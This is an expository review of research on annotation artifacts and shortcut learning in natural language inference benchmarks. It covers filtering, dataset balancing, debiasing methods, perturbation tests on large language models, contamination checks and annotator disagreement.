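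Repetition explains much of this. For a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote the contradiction "Two women are swimming in a pool." Swimming in a pool contradicts almost any caption that doesn't involve a pool, and GPT-4 used the idea often. The word "swimming" occurs about 16,000 times in the training hypotheses it wrote, and 92% of these are contradictions. There are about 45,000 contradictions in total, so roughly a third must contain the word.

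Checking the labels would not have revealed the problem. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300 pairs, slightly more than the 93% they agreed with in SNLI. The models had not copied SNLI, since their hypotheses shared few words with the human-written ones for the same caption and label.

GPT-4's hypotheses were nevertheless similar to those written by SNLI's workers, but more predictable. A BERT model trained on SNLI's hypotheses labelled 88% of GPT-4's correctly, 16 points more than on SNLI itself. These results are for unfiltered text from 2023 models and a prompt that didn't ask for variety. Newer models or better prompts may do better, but a dataset builder would have to run the hypothesis-only test to find out.

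### Deleting the predictable pairs

Instead of preventing clues, one can collect the data first and then delete pairs that are too easy to predict. The best-known method is AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied to SNLI. Nobody has to list the clues in advance. The algorithm works as follows:

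1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random tenth of the training pairs, then set those pairs aside.
2. Use this RoBERTa to turn every other pair into a list of numbers.
3. Split these pairs at random into two parts. Train a simple linear classifier on the numbers from one part and have it label the other. Repeat this with many random splits.
4. Give each pair a predictability score, the share of these classifiers that labelled it correctly when it was not in their training part.
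5. Delete the pairs with the highest scores, provided they are above a threshold, and go back to step 3. Stop when too few pairs are above the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

Suppose 50 classifiers label a pair they haven't trained on, and 45 get it right. The pair's score is 0.90, which is above a threshold of 0.75, so it is a candidate for deletion. Repeating the process matters because deleting some pairs changes which clues work on the rest. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of pairs at once, using a single model, RoBERTa still scored 72.1% on what was left, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

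Filtering cut SNLI from 550,000 training pairs to 92,000. The table compares the filtered set with a random sample of the same size. In the last column, the test pairs are filtered too.

| | All of SNLI | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| Human estimate | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

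RoBERTa falls from 4 points above the human estimate to 15 points below it. Only about 4 of the 30 points it loses are due to the smaller training set. The hypothesis-only score also falls sharply, but at 48.5% it is still well above the one third expected from guessing, so deleting five sixths of SNLI did not remove all the clues.

Filtering can also improve what a model learns. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 182,000 SNLI pairs kept by a milder filter, then tested it on the non-entailed half of HANS. Its accuracy on the subsequence pairs was 46.3%, compared with 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 19.6% after training on 182,000 randomly chosen pairs. Accuracy on the constituent pairs improved similarly, though with large differences between runs.

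The main objection to AFLite is that it deletes valid inferences along with the clues. Its classifiers use RoBERTa's representation of both sentences, so they can predict a pair's label because the hypothesis contains "outdoors" or because RoBERTa has learned that dogs are animals. AFLite treats both cases alike. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may remove examples that are simply easy, and estimated human performance fell by 10 points after filtering.

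Wrong labels probably also contribute to that fall. If every mislabelled pair survived the filter, deleting five sixths of the data would make such pairs six times as common. The filter also uses RoBERTa's own representation, which puts RoBERTa at a disadvantage on the remaining pairs. When a weaker model, ESIM, supplied the representation instead, RoBERTa scored 78.9%. The 62.6% score therefore shows that a much harder test can be built from SNLI, but not that RoBERTa relied on shortcuts for the other 30 points.

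### Should a single word ever predict the label?

AFLite doesn't require anyone to specify which patterns are illegitimate. Gardner and colleagues set a very strict standard in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. In their example, the word "amazing" alone should not count as evidence that a review is positive, because the rest of the sentence may negate it or make it sarcastic. Similarly, a hypothesis containing "sleeping" can have any of the three labels, depending on the premise. By their standard, each word in an ideal dataset would occur equally often with each label.

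Their *z* statistic shows how far SNLI is from this ideal. "Sleeping" occurs 1,747 times in the part of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak analysed, and 84% of these hypotheses are contradictions. This gives

z = (0.84 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 1,747) = 0.507 / 0.0113 ≈ 45.

A value above 2 would be unusual for a single word, and chance cannot explain 45. About 1,470 of the occurrences of "sleeping" are in contradictions and 280 are in the other two classes combined. Balancing the word would require deleting about three quarters of the hypotheses that contain it, or writing some 2,650 new ones that are entailed or neutral. Each deletion or addition would also change the counts of the other words in that sentence.

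The test becomes stricter as a dataset grows. If 35% of a word's occurrences are in contradictions, *z* is 0.35 for 100 occurrences and 3.5 for 10,000. A slight preference among writers that nobody could detect in a small dataset therefore becomes detectable in a large one, and a model trained on the large one can learn it.

Román Jaimes tried to balance SNLI by adding pairs. He listed two-word sequences that are strongly linked to a label, such as "nobody is" and "is sleeping". He then had a language model rewrite the premises of thousands of pairs containing these sequences, to change the label while keeping the hypothesis the same. For instance, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" became a contradiction when the new premise put the boys' trampoline inside. He used other language model prompts to check each rewritten pair, and kept only the pairs that passed every check.

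He then trained ELECTRA-Small further on these pairs, mixed with their originals and an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs. The model labelled both the original and the rewritten version correctly 63.5% of the time before this training and 81.0% after, while its accuracy on SNLI fell by one point, to 88.4%. The same procedure produced the training and test pairs, so some of the gain may come from the model adapting to rewritten premises.

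The new pairs don't fully balance the clues either, because they only turn contradictions into entailments and entailments into contradictions. A phrase like "nobody is", which used to occur only in contradictions, is now split evenly between the two labels. A model can no longer get the answer from the phrase alone, but it can still rule out neutral. By the standard of Gardner and colleagues, the phrase should occur equally often with all three labels.

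Schwartz and Stanovsky object to the whole approach in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022). Part of their argument is that balancing single words is not enough, because a model can use combinations. Suppose the captions all show people who are awake, and a dataset contains these hypotheses equally often:

| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| **asleep** | The man is asleep. (contradiction) | The man is not asleep. (entailment) |
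| **awake** | The man is awake. (entailment) | The man is not awake. (contradiction) |

"Asleep", "awake" and "not" each occur equally often with both labels, so none of them is a clue by itself. But a classifier that looks at two words together can label every hypothesis correctly without the premise. One could also balance pairs of words, then groups of three, and so on. If every combination were balanced, identical sentence pairs would have different labels, so there would be nothing left to learn.

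Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that balancing a dataset removes common sense and world knowledge. People rely on expectations about what is normally true when a text leaves something out. If a dataset described experts as unaware of what is happening as often as aware, a model trained on it would learn to ignore the reasonable expectation that experts usually know. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend giving models richer context, letting them decline to answer, and relying less on fine-tuning with huge datasets, which is how models learn the small correlations.

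The two sides are partly concerned with different things. Gardner and colleagues describe what a label should depend on. Their requirement is reasonable for a test, since an answer from general knowledge doesn't show that a model read the premise. Schwartz and Stanovsky are more convincing about training, since a model that has unlearned its expectations would be less useful on ordinary text. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) similarly say in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* that the case for removing a bias depends on the goal, and that some biases help when a model will only see more data of the same kind.

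### Letting a second model absorb the clue

Debiasing methods try to stop the model from learning the dataset's shortcuts without changing the data. One of the most common is product of experts, which Ravuru and Srivastava trace to work by Clark and colleagues in 2019, among others. A biased model, such as a hypothesis-only classifier, first learns these shortcuts. It then stays fixed while the main model, which reads both sentences, trains alongside it.

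Let *m*<sub>y</sub> be the probability that the main model gives to label *y*, and *b*<sub>y</sub> the probability from the biased model. The combined probability is

p<sub>y</sub> = m<sub>y</sub> b<sub>y</sub> / (m<sub>E</sub> b<sub>E</sub> + m<sub>N</sub> b<sub>N</sub> + m<sub>C</sub> b<sub>C</sub>),

where E, N and C stand for the three labels. Training adjusts the main model to make the combined probability of the correct label as high as possible. After training, the biased model has done its job, and the main model labels the test pairs by itself.

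Suppose the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping." The biased model has learned that hypotheses like this are usually contradictions, while the main model favors entailment. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Biased model | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Product | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.168 |
| Combined (product divided by 0.232) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

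Training pushes up the correct label's score with a strength equal to 1 minus that label's current probability. If the premise says that the man is cooking, the correct label is contradiction. In ordinary training the push would be 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. With the combined probability it is only 0.28, because the biased model raises the probability of contradiction from 0.20 to 0.72. Training therefore does little to teach the main model that "sleeping" means contradiction.

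If the man in the premise is napping on a bench, the correct label is entailment. The push is now 0.83 instead of 0.50, because the biased model gives contradiction a probability of 0.84 and entailment only 0.08. For entailment to be more probable than contradiction in the combination, the main model must give it more than 10.5 times the probability it gives contradiction, which it can do only by using the premise.

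A model trained this way will lose some accuracy on an ordinary test set, because the clue it hasn't learned still works there. The biased model also learns any real knowledge that helps it predict the label, which makes the main model less likely to learn that knowledge. Removing the word-overlap shortcut requires a biased model that can detect it, which a hypothesis-only classifier can't.

Some methods with the same name work differently. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, gives each training pair less weight the more confident the biased model is, whether or not that model is right. This also reduces the weight of the napping example, where the clue misleads and the main model has most to learn. His ELECTRA-Small scored 89.1% on SNLI, compared with 89.3% after ordinary training, and agreed with the hypothesis-only model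 on 45.0% of pairs, compared with 49.9%. Mathew interprets the lower agreement as less reliance on bias. But a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right, which was on either 45.8% or 57.7% of pairs (the paper gives both figures). Agreement of 50% is therefore no sign of a problem, and a drop to 45% is weak evidence of improvement.

### Penalising a label that the hypothesis can predict

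Belinkov and colleagues approached the problem from the opposite direction. If a model had to predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label, clues in the hypothesis would be no help. Predicting a whole sentence is very hard, but the rules of probability turn the task into something simpler:

log p(premise | label, hypothesis) = log p(label | premise, hypothesis) + log p(premise | hypothesis) − log p(label | hypothesis).

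The first term on the right is what an ordinary NLI model learns to maximise. Belinkov and colleagues treat the second as a constant. The third, which is subtracted, is the score of a hypothesis-only classifier, so they attach one to the part of the model that encodes the hypothesis. The classifier learns to predict the label, while the rest of the model learns to make that prediction difficult. The setting α controls how much the third term counts.

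They first tried this on an artificial dataset where the premise and hypothesis are single letters, and the premise entails the hypothesis if the letters match. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis had an extra "c". An ordinary model learned to predict entailment from the "c" and scored 50% on test pairs without it, no better than guessing. A model trained with a strong enough penalty scored 100%.

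The gains on real data were much smaller. When InferSent was trained on SNLI and tested on twelve other datasets, the penalty raised accuracy on nine of them, but by only 0.2 to 2 points on eight of the nine. It lowered accuracy on SNLI itself by up to 2.3 points. It also lowered accuracy on SNLI's hard subset, where one would have expected it to help.

A second version, which pairs hypotheses with random premises and penalises the model for predicting the label anyway, produced larger gains. Accuracy rose by 31 points on SICK, to 56.8%, and by 13 points on SPR, to 65.4%. Both scores are almost exactly what a model would get by always choosing the most common label in the dataset. The model may have started to give that label more often, so these gains are not good evidence of better inference.

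### Debiased models on ordinary and diagnostic tests

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compares ten debiasing methods on BERT-base trained on MultiNLI. The results are averages over five runs, and the diagnostic set appears to be HANS.

| Training method | MultiNLI | Diagnostic set | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% | 62.4% | 62.9% |
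| Product of experts | 83.8% | 69.7% | 61.9% |
| GroupDRO | 84.3% | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 66.5% |

Product of experts gained 7 points on the diagnostic set, the least of the ten methods, and lost about a point on each of the other sets. GroupDRO sorts the training pairs into groups, such as entailments with high overlap and contradictions with high overlap, and concentrates training on the group where the model does worst. It helped more on the diagnostic set but hardly at all on the stress tests. A method can evidently remove one shortcut without making the model more reliable in general.

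InterpoLL, the new method, did best on both. It starts by training a very small model, which tends to learn only the easiest patterns. The pairs that the small model gets wrong count as exceptions to the shortcuts. Whenever the main model trains on a pair that follows the shortcuts, InterpoLL mixes that pair's internal representation with the representation of a random exception that has the same label:

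z = (1 − λ) × (representation of the ordinary pair) + λ × (representation of the exception),

where λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The blend still belongs to the same label, but the clue in it is weaker, so the model has to rely more on whatever the two pairs have in common. The method also helped larger models. On HANS, the three-billion-parameter version of T5 rose from 78.9% to 84.5%.

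Korakakis and colleagues criticise earlier methods for mostly changing the final layer, which turns a model's internal representation into a label. They cite Mendelson and Belinkov, who found that debiasing can even strengthen the traces of a shortcut inside the model. So a debiased model may still contain the information that "sleeping" suggests contradiction but rely on it less for its answer.

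Most of these methods require knowing the shortcuts in advance or guessing them from a weak model's mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK system looks for them automatically. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any pair. UNMASK keeps the patterns that are linked to a label in two separate parts of the data. To check whether a trained model uses each remaining pattern, the system rewords examples to remove that pattern, as in the test of word overlap on ordinary text.

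On MultiNLI, UNMASK selected ten patterns, including three versions of word overlap for entailment, negation in the hypothesis for contradiction, and hypothesis length for neutral, all of which researchers had already found by hand. BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa six. Neither used the pattern in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", although it makes the odds of contradiction ten times higher. The models may have learned to read such sentences properly, or they may use another clue that gives them the same information.

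In a control experiment relevant to the dispute about balancing, UNMASK found words strongly linked to positive or negative film reviews, but rewording the reviews without them changed the model's predictions by less than one percentage point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that such words express what the task measures. Training the model not to rely on them barely changed its accuracy, so treating these correlations as artifacts brought no benefit.

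For MultiNLI, they gave the confirmed patterns to a simple biased model. They then trained BERT and RoBERTa with a version of product of experts that also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. Accuracy on HANS rose by 12.6 points to 65.0% for BERT and by 4.1 points to 78.6% for RoBERTa. BERT lost at most 1.2 points on MultiNLI examples from the same genres as its training data. Product of experts without the extra weighting did nearly as well.

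BERT's gain is less certain than it looks, because it is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points after debiasing. The debiased BERT's 65.0% is also only slightly higher than the 62.4% that Korakakis and colleagues report for an ordinary BERT on what seems to be the same test. Debiased and ordinary models are therefore comparable only within a single study.

More drastic methods did worse. LEACE, which removes the directions that encode the confirmed patterns from BERT's internal representation, lowered its MultiNLI score by about 15 points, presumably because those directions also carry information needed for the task. Retraining only BERT's final layer on balanced data lowered the score by 3.4 points without a compensating gain on HANS. Yet the same method worked best of all at making a toxic-comment detector fairer to different groups of people. Ravuru and Srivastava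 suggest that NLI shortcuts are spread over too many sentence patterns for changing the last layer to undo them.

Weakening the known shortcuts did not make the models good at inference in general. RoBERTa trained with product of experts scored 78.0% on HANS but 31.8%, 27.4% and 29.8% on the three rounds of ANLI, all below the 33.3% expected from guessing. It had not trained on ANLI, whose writers chose sentences to fool similar models. UNMASK can also find only shortcuts that a simple test on the text can express, so it would miss, for example, a link between a label and a topic or writing style.

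## Do large language models use the same shortcuts?

Most of the debiasing methods above assume that a model learns its shortcuts from the benchmark's own training set. A prompted language model is not normally trained on that set, but its pretraining data may include the test pairs and their labels, copied from the web. Its correct answers may therefore come from inference, shortcuts or memorization.

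Accuracy on intact pairs can't distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers have therefore damaged the pairs, for example by deleting all the nouns, so that a person could hardly do the inference. If a model still gives the right labels, it is probably getting them in some other way. Researchers first tried these changes, called perturbations, on fine-tuned encoders.

### Deleted nouns and shuffled words

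In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted one class of words at a time from both sentences in MultiNLI pairs. A BERT model trained on ordinary pairs scored 83.7% on intact development pairs and 69.8% when the nouns were deleted from them. When they deleted nouns only from the training set, BERT scored 80.7% on intact pairs. They argue that nobody could infer anything from sentences with such deletions, so BERT must be using clues that remain after the deletion.

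This claim is too strong for some pairs. In one that BERT labelled correctly, removing the nouns left "To be sure, not all are" as the premise and "Every single is a" as the hypothesis. A person could reasonably guess "contradiction" from "not all" and "every single" without knowing the nouns.

RoBERTa did much worse on damaged pairs from ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool a model. Removing the nouns lowered its accuracy from 73.8% to 43.7% on the first round and from 44.4% to 32.4% on the third. Shuffling the words lowered it to between 34% and 36% on all three rounds, close to chance. Talman and colleagues conclude that ANLI is a better test than MultiNLI.

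Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, put the words of each sentence in 100 random orders, with no word left in its original place. Their RoBERTa model scored 90.6% on intact MultiNLI pairs. When it labelled an intact pair correctly, it gave the same label to 71% of the shuffled versions on average. Its accuracy on shuffled pairs works out at roughly 67%. For 98.7% of the pairs, it labelled at least one of the 100 shuffled versions correctly, but this proves little because random guessing would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

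Two experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. Sinha and colleagues had picked only shuffled pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so the comparison favours RoBERTa, but the low scores confirm that the shuffled sentences are hard for people.

After RoBERTa was retrained to be unsure about shuffled sentences, the share of pairs for which it labelled at least one shuffled version correctly fell from 98% to 33%, while its accuracy on intact pairs stayed at about 91%. RoBERTa therefore did not need to give confident answers to shuffled sentences to perform well on intact ones.

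### How much performance survives

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who had both worked on the 2021 study, repeated the experiments with eight language models. They ran four open models themselves (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3) and used four through online services (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7). Only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering.

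Drops in accuracy are hard to compare when the starting scores differ. In the 2021 experiments, losing the nouns cost BERT 13.9 points on MultiNLI and RoBERTa 12.0 points on ANLI's third round. The two drops look alike, but RoBERTa had only 11 points above chance to lose. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore calculate the share of above-chance performance that a system retains:

R = 100 × (s<sub>perturbed</sub> − c) / (s<sub>intact</sub> − c).

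Here *s* is the system's accuracy and *c* is chance accuracy, which is 33.3% with three labels. For BERT on MultiNLI without nouns,

R = 100 × (69.8 − 33.3) / (83.7 − 33.3) = 100 × 36.5 / 50.4 ≈ 72.

BERT kept 72% of its lead over chance. For RoBERTa on ANLI's third round, R is about −8, so it lost its whole lead.

Language models often give the same answer to most pairs when the input makes no sense. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MultiNLI pairs without nouns, compared with 52% of intact pairs. A model might still score entailment higher for one pair than for another, yet answer "neutral" to both. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtract each answer's average score over all pairs from its score for the current pair, then pick the answer with the highest result. This correction, which they call centring, raises DeepSeek's R from 22% to 49%.

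The table shows accuracy on intact pairs and R with the nouns removed. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds. Mistral and Grok don't report scores for each answer, so their R is uncentred.

| System | MultiNLI, intact | MultiNLI, R | ANLI, intact | ANLI, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
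| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

The systems that answer directly kept 36–72% of their lead over chance on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. The prompted models therefore resemble the fine-tuned encoder in this respect, although they had no task-specific training. The larger and smaller OLMo 3 models kept nearly the same share on MultiNLI, even though the larger one scored ten points higher on intact ANLI pairs.

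Grok 4.7 kept about as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. This is too little evidence to credit its reasoning, because it is only one model and was tested on only 400 pairs per dataset, which leaves a margin of error of more than ten points on its MultiNLI figure. The paper overstates the contrast with the other systems, claiming that they all kept at least twice as much on MultiNLI as on ANLI, when Mistral kept 36% on MultiNLI and 23% on ANLI.

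Clues in the hypothesis are one possible reason for the gap between the benchmarks, but deleting the nouns also probably removes more information from ANLI. The word counts in Talman and colleagues work out to about 8 nouns per MultiNLI pair and 28 per pair in ANLI's first round, where the premises are much longer. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the models rely on MultiNLI's clues.

### Did the models remember the answers?

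MultiNLI has been online since 2017, so it may well be in language models' training data. If the models can recognise its pairs even with the nouns removed, memorisation could explain why they do so well on them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of contamination (test material in a model's training data) in three ways.

First, they hid one word of a pair and asked Qwen to fill it in. They chose only words that occurred nowhere else in the pair, so Qwen could not copy the answer from the other sentence. Second, they measured the probability OLMo and Qwen gave to the least predictable words of each pair. A high value suggests that the model was trained on the text. Third, they searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for exact matches of sequences of 13 words or word pieces from the pairs.

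| | MultiNLI | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words that Qwen recovered | 29% | 34% | 31% | 27% |
| OLMo's score for unpredictable words (higher means more familiar) | −1.88 | −1.07 | −1.03 | −1.49 |
| Premises found in the training data | 21% | 72% | 71% | 34% |
| Long hypotheses found | 18 of 448 | 10 of 273 | 5 of 218 | 3 of 228 |

OLMo's training data contained far more of ANLI's premises than of MultiNLI's, presumably because the first two rounds of ANLI use passages from Wikipedia. Yet OLMo performed much better on damaged MultiNLI pairs than on damaged ANLI pairs, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity with the text made the difference.

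Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared pairs whose premises they had found with pairs whose premises they had not, across four models, four test sets and five perturbations. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, but the differences went in both directions, and about four significant results would be expected by chance.

This evidence mostly concerns the premises. Training on a Wikipedia passage does not expose a model to the hypothesis that a worker later wrote for it, or to the label. Training on whole labelled pairs would be more worrying, but there were too few matching hypotheses to test for that. The search also misses reformatted copies of the benchmark.

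Madaan and colleagues had already looked for inflated scores in 2024. They trained their own two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. They then compared accuracy on each whole benchmark with accuracy on the pairs that shared no word sequences with that data. Large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI overlapped with it, but leaving out the overlapping pairs hardly changed the scores. Almost every ANLI pair overlapped at least partly, so too few clean pairs remained for a reliable comparison. They too suspect that most of the overlap comes from publicly available premises.

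### Pairs with a giveaway hypothesis

Shortcuts and memorization predict different results. If a model uses clues in the hypothesis to cope with perturbed text, its accuracy should fall less on pairs that have such clues, as long as the perturbation leaves the clues in place. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on MultiNLI's hypotheses. It scored 54.3%, and they used it to split the test pairs into easy and hard subsets.

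Removing nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's accuracy by 7.5 points less on the easy pairs than on the hard ones. The difference was 10.2 points when the words were shuffled and 18.1 points when the premise was removed. The smaller OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern. The pattern reversed when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", "no" and "never". Accuracy then fell 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy pairs than on the hard ones.

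OLMo's scores without the premise also indicate that a prompted model can use these clues. Given only MultiNLI's hypotheses, the larger OLMo kept 39% of its lead over chance. Its accuracy was about 56%, slightly better than that of the classifier trained on those hypotheses. By contrast, the models that Chomphooyod and colleagues prompted with only SEA-NLI's hypotheses scored below chance, but those scores were uncentred.

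The other five models fit the pattern less well. Muse Glimmer lost less on easy pairs under only two of the perturbations. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs when nouns were removed, the reverse of the prediction. DeepSeek showed the expected difference only when the premise was missing, and Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference. On MultiNLI, the evidence that models use clues in the hypothesis therefore comes mainly from three of the eight models. The rest may use shortcuts that the classifier can't detect, such as word overlap. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also can't rule out memorization for the hosted models.

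The reversal could also have another explanation. "Not" is a clue to contradiction, but it is also part of what a sentence means, so removing it will lower accuracy even for a model that relies on the sentence's meaning. If easy pairs contain more negation, removing it should lower accuracy more on those pairs, whether or not the model was using the word as a shortcut.

### New pairs that no model could remember

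To rule out memorization, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs. They took the premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and discarded any sentence that shared a 13-word sequence with OLMo's training data. They used two language models that were not being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, to write the hypotheses in two styles. For the first style, they gave the models MultiNLI's instructions and examples from its training set. For the second, they told the models not to use the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions.

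Fourteen volunteers then labelled the pairs without knowing the intended answers. The researchers kept a pair only if every label it received matched the intended one and nobody reported a problem. This left 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style and 148 without the clues. Each of the other 52 pairs consists of a sentence from the first version of a Wikipedia article and one from its current version.

The two styles differed as planned. The classifier trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses correctly labelled 65.5% of the MultiNLI-style pairs and 41.9% of the others. Negation appeared in 39% of the MultiNLI-style contradictions and in none of the other contradictions.

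This table gives R for each style, first without nouns and then with only nouns and verbs left.

| Model | No nouns, MultiNLI style | No nouns, clues avoided | Nouns and verbs only, MultiNLI style | Nouns and verbs only, clues avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
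| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | not tested | not tested |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the pairs in MultiNLI's style. When only nouns and verbs were left, the seven models tested kept more of it on the pairs that avoided the clues. Memorization can't explain this difference, since none of the models had seen either group of pairs.

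Results on the easy and hard subsets also support this. With nouns removed, easy pairs in the MultiNLI-style group lost 11 to 28 points less than hard ones, and the difference was reliable for seven of the eight models. The hosted models and Grok can therefore use these clues, although they showed little sign of it on MultiNLI. One reason may be that the clues are stronger here. The same classifier gets only 54.3% on the real MultiNLI, and Proebsting and Poliak found that language models tend to write more predictable hypotheses than people do.

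The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be, because the models all answered the same few hundred questions. For DeepSeek, the difference without nouns is only four points. The hypotheses that avoid the clues are longer, so the clues are not the only difference between the styles. Most pairs have a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native speaker of English. On the 32 pairs with several labels, agreement between volunteers was good, at 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

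### What the models do with intact sentences

The same new pairs provide the strongest evidence that these models don't need the clues. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on intact pairs that avoid the clues, and between 98% and 100% on intact pairs in MultiNLI's style. The clues therefore raised their scores by at most five points, and by less than four for most models, whereas a model that depended on the clues would have done far worse without them.

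These scores come from fairly simple questions, because the researchers removed every pair on which a volunteer disagreed with the intended label or saw a problem. About one in seven labels on the generated pairs didn't match the intended one. The instructions excluded only the best-known clues, so models may still be able to solve some pairs by relying on shared words. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models can't draw ordinary inferences.

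The two findings are compatible because they concern different situations. When the nouns are removed, as in "The had been found in a in the", a language model has to use whatever is left, like the partial-input baselines that Srikanth and Rudinger discuss. Its answer shows which clues it can fall back on, but not how much it uses them when the nouns are there.

To find out whether large language models use the same shortcuts, researchers would have to change the correct label of intact sentence pairs while keeping the clue, as Srikanth and Rudinger did with RoBERTa. Deleting words can't answer the question. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis say their own results do not mean the models fail to understand the pairs. They add that doing well on altered text isn't always a sign of shortcuts, since models also did well on damaged medical questions by drawing on what they already knew.

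All these figures depend on one prompt per task, which for NLI asked whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. A different wording could change the absolute scores. Muse Glimmer, for example, scored 67% on MultiNLI but 99% on the new pairs in the same style after centring, so its low MultiNLI score comes partly from a strong preference for one answer. Comparisons within one model are safer, because the prompt stays the same.

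### Mistakes on pairs that people dispute

A model can also lose points for an answer that many people would accept. Madaan and colleagues examined this with ChaosNLI, a 2020 dataset in which 100 people labelled each of about 1,500 pairs from SNLI and 1,500 from MultiNLI. In one MultiNLI pair, the premise is "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis includes "there are no apologies about it". The original label is contradiction, but 48 people chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral.

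Entropy measures how divided the annotators are:

H = −(p<sub>E</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>E</sub> + p<sub>N</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>N</sub> + p<sub>C</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>C</sub>),

where each *p* is the share of people who chose that label, and a label that nobody chose adds nothing. Entropy is 0 bits if everyone agrees and 1.585 bits if the three labels are equally popular. For the apology pair it is about 1.40 bits. In another pair, the premise says that one could annex Cuba but "they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis calls annexation a great idea. Here 69 people chose contradiction and 31 neutral, so the entropy is 0.89 bits.

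The largest model Madaan and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 405B, was usually right when people agreed, and its accuracy fell as entropy rose. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, showed this trend much less clearly. The researchers also read 40 of the large model's MultiNLI answers, focusing on those marked wrong, and found some ambiguity in every pair. In the Cuba pair, for example, the model answered "neutral", as did 31 of the 100 people.

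They then replaced the original labels with the most popular choice among the 100 annotators, which changed 32% of the labels in the MultiNLI sample and 25% in the SNLI sample. The large model's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 69.7% on MultiNLI and from 64.6% to 67.3% on SNLI. The model still disagreed with the new labels on about three pairs in ten. These pairs are much harder than average, so the share of doubtful labels in the full benchmarks must be lower.

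A small clue could also affect a model's answer on an ambiguous pair. Errors on disputed pairs therefore don't prove that a model reads carefully, but they make it harder to attribute its remaining mistakes to shortcuts. Disagreement may also explain some odd results on MultiNLI, such as Grok's 71.8%, 17 points below the score of the much smaller OLMo 3 7B. Grok got 98% of the new pairs in MultiNLI's style right, so it may interpret vague pairs differently from MultiNLI's workers, perhaps more strictly.

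Madaan and colleagues suggest looking at more than a model's top answer. They compared the probabilities a model gives to the three labels with the share of the 100 people who chose each one. Larger models came closer to the human split, but the splits from two groups of people were still far closer to each other than any model's probabilities were to the human split.

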